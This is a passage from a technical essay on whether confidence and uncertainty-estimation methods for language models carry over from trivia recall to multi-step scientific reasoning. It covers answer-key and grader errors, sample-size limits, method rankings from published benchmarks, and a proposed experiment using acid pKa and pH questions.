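Whether a model reasons before it answers can greatly affect how well an uncertainty method works. In tests by Ou and colleagues, a version of DegMat had an AUROC of 0.46 on GSM8K when the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave only an answer, and 0.88 when it reasoned first. The questions were the same, although the model's accuracy also rose sharply. A study that lets a model reason on science questions but not on trivia would therefore compare two ways of answering as well as two kinds of question.

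### Wrong keys and wrong marks

Every measure depends on correct marking, and errors in the answer key are probably more common for expert science than for trivia. FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers in the chemistry and biology part of Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. If that estimate is right, these errors alone could make a well-calibrated model look badly overconfident.

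Faulty answer keys also lower AUROC. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers, all with a high score, and 50 wrong ones, all with a low score, so its true AUROC is 1. If the key marks 15 of the right answers as wrong, 65 answers count as wrong, and AUROC drops to (50 + 15 × ½)/65, or 0.88. Refitting on answers marked with the same key would make the problem worse, because the correction would then reproduce the key's errors.

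The grader also makes mistakes. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, GPT-4's verdicts on claims in biographies matched human ones for 98% of claims in English but 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. If a grader's accuracy differed this much between trivia and physics, the effect could look like a failure to transfer. Suppose 80% of answers are right on both sets, and the grader is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. Measured accuracy would be 79% with a grader that is right 98% of the time and 73% with one that is right 89% of the time. Chhikara found that smaller models often misjudged answers when they acted as graders. Numerical answers to science questions avoid some of these errors because a program can compare the numbers, provided that it handles units and rounding correctly.

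Researchers can check confidence scores on multi-step questions without an answer key. The chance of getting a two-step question right cannot be higher than the chance of getting its second step right once the first answer is supplied. Matta and colleagues asked a reasoning model two-step factual questions and used agreement among 16 answers as a measure of confidence. On 31% of questions, confidence in the whole question was higher than confidence in its second step. With 16 samples, an agreement score has a standard error of up to 0.125, so sampling error probably explains some of these cases. The model's stated confidence broke the rule far less often, mainly because it was nearly always close to 1. The check can reveal scores that make no sense as probabilities, but scores that pass it may still be inaccurate.

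### How many questions a test needs

Specialist science sets are often too small to settle the question. The "diamond" subset of GPQA has 198 questions, or about 20 per bin if they spread evenly over ten bins. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a bin's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{19.8}} \approx 0.11$$

so about a third of such bins would be off by more than 11 points through chance alone. A perfectly calibrated method with evenly spread scores would have an ECE of about 0.07 on a set of this size. Testoni and Calixto used 145 questions for each common medical specialty, which leaves even fewer per bin.

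Measuring accuracy in each of ten confidence bins with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 answers per bin, or 1,000 questions in all. Asking the same 198 questions five times is not a substitute, because a model tends to get the same ones wrong each time. AUROC needs fewer questions, but still more than many studies have. With 99 right and 99 wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.035, so a difference of 0.05 between trivia and GPQA could easily be chance.

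### Whether the order of methods survives

The weakest of the four claims is also the easiest to test with published results. The LM-Polygraph benchmark covers 28 methods on TriviaQA and GSM8K with two base models. GSM8K contains school mathematics rather than science, but its problems require several dependent steps. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for five of the methods.

| Method | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Stable LM 2 12B, TriviaQA | Stable LM 2 12B, GSM8K |
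|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegMat | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| P(True) | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

DegMat ranked first on TriviaQA for both Mistral and Stable LM, tied with one other method for Mistral. On GSM8K it ranked 17th for Mistral and 21st for Stable LM, so TriviaQA results would have been a poor basis for choosing a method to use on GSM8K.

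A rank correlation measures how well two orders match, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Across all 28 methods, the correlation between TriviaQA and GSM8K, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.3 for Mistral and 0.4 for Stable LM. Eight methods that were close to useless on TriviaQA raise these figures, because most of them also did poorly on GSM8K. Among the other 20, the correlation is about −0.3 for Mistral and −0.2 for Stable LM. Many of these 20 had similar scores on TriviaQA, so their exact order there means little, but nothing suggests that it predicts their order on GSM8K.

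Rankings of methods correlate more strongly when the tasks are similar. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared 27 methods on models that locate items on a computer screen. Across 120 pairs of conditions, the average rank correlation was 0.705, and the ranking was most stable when only the dataset changed and the model stayed the same. The study deliberately examined which method to choose and did not assess whether the scores were calibrated. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which studied automatic marking of students' answers, found that the ranking hardly depended on the prompt and varied moderately between models, but that the best method might depend on the task or even the question.

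The ranking of methods also depends on the metric, even within one test. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) tested probes built on different internal features and applied them to new datasets. Probes on averaged activations had the best AUROC, while those on a measure of internal variance had the lowest ECE.

A method that does best on average can still fail on one kind of task. In the study by Ou and colleagues, DegMat and a close relative had the best average results, but with Qwen3-4B both had an AUROC of 0.48 on the programming problems in HumanEval, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence had 0.66 on the same problems. HumanEval is small, so these figures have wide margins of error, but they give no evidence that either method worked there.

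Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on questions closer to science, using 1,810 clinical questions sorted into six types. Semantic entropy did better overall than token probabilities or stated confidence. Definition questions, which resemble encyclopedia entries, were the easiest for most models, and questions about medical procedures were among the hardest. The uncertainty scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types.

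The study reports results by question type for only one method that gives confidence scores, semantic entropy, so it cannot show whether another score would have done better on diagnosis or treatment. It also breaks down conformal prediction by question type, but that method produces sets of possible answers, which the study judged by how often a set included the right answer and how large it was. The models rank differently depending on the measure. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best discrimination on every question type despite low accuracy and poor calibration. The biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination there.

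### A decisive experiment

Existing comparisons control some of these factors but not others. Steyvers and colleagues trained on trivia and tested on arithmetic, and vice versa, but accuracy differed greatly between the two question sets. Zeng and colleagues compared recall with graduate science, but the topics and formats also differed. A stronger experiment would use recall and reasoning questions that cover the same scientific topics, share a format, and are answered by the model with equal accuracy.

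For example, a recall question could ask for the pKa of chloroacetic acid (about 2.86), which measures the acid's strength. A reasoning question could ask for the pH of a 0.10 molar solution of an acid with a pKa of 2.86 (about 1.96). Both answers are numbers with two decimal places, so a program can mark them with the same tolerance. The reasoning question supplies the pKa, so a wrong answer cannot result from failing to recall it.

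The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Write several thousand questions of each kind. Make recall harder by choosing more obscure acids, and make reasoning harder by adding steps, such as mixing in a base and then diluting the solution.
2. Check every calculated answer with a program and every measured value against two reference works.
3. Use other models' answers to select sets of equal difficulty, and confirm on fresh answers that the model under test is about equally accurate on both.
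4. Set aside 1,000 questions of each kind for testing, and fit every method on the rest: once on recall, once on reasoning and once on a mixture.
5. Test each version on both kinds of question, with the model reasoning first on all of them and then on none of them.

It is essential to fit the method on reasoning as well as recall, to show the best it can do on derivations. Transfer should be tested in both directions because it can work better in one than in the other. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) trained classifiers on features of the text in which models explained their confidence. A classifier trained on SQuAD, a set of reading questions, had an AUROC of 0.67 on legal questions, but one trained on legal questions had only 0.51 on SQuAD. Classifiers transferred moderately well between two mathematics sets (0.64 and 0.68) but performed at chance between recall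 and calculation. The recall and calculation sets also differed in topic and format, whereas the acid questions would not.

The researchers should choose their thresholds before collecting any data. With 1,000 test questions of each kind and about half the answers right, AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.015, and chance would add about 0.03 to the ECE of a perfectly calibrated method. That makes the following thresholds reasonable:

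| Claim | Result that counts for transfer | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same method is best | The winner on recall is within 0.02 of the best AUROC on reasoning | Another method beats it by 0.05 or more |
| The scores separate right from wrong | The version fitted on recall has an AUROC within 0.05 of the version fitted on reasoning | The version fitted on recall is near 0.5 and the other is near 0.75 |
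| Calibrated after refitting | ECE is below 0.05 and the Brier score is clearly below $a(1-a)$ | The Brier score is no better than $a(1-a)$ |
| Calibrated with no refitting | The version fitted on recall meets the same two conditions unchanged | It meets them on recall but is overconfident on reasoning at the same accuracy |

If a method has an AUROC near 0.5 on reasoning questions even after being fitted on them, it finds no useful signal in derivations. That is not a transfer problem, and more varied training data would probably not help. If the version fitted on reasoning does well on those questions and the version fitted on recall does not, the signal exists, and the chemist needs marked chemistry problems to find it. If a version fitted on both kinds of question does as well on each as a version fitted on that kind alone, one method can serve both.

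A further test is to vary the number of steps while keeping accuracy the same, which would require easier steps in the longer problems. If overconfidence grows from two steps to ten, dependent reasoning itself is the likely cause. If overconfidence appears only when accuracy falls, difficulty explains it, as in LifeEval.

Testing at matched accuracy helps to show why a method fails, but chemists do not get to choose questions of matched difficulty. Researchers should therefore repeat the final test on problem sets with a natural mix of easy and hard questions. A method could pass at matched accuracy and still be 25 points overconfident on a hard exam. It would then need refitting for that exam, as conformal cut-offs do when the questions change.

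The experiment would also have to cover base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models, since a result for one kind may not hold for another. Even a clearly positive result would apply only to problems with one checkable answer, not to explanations or forecasts of experimental results.
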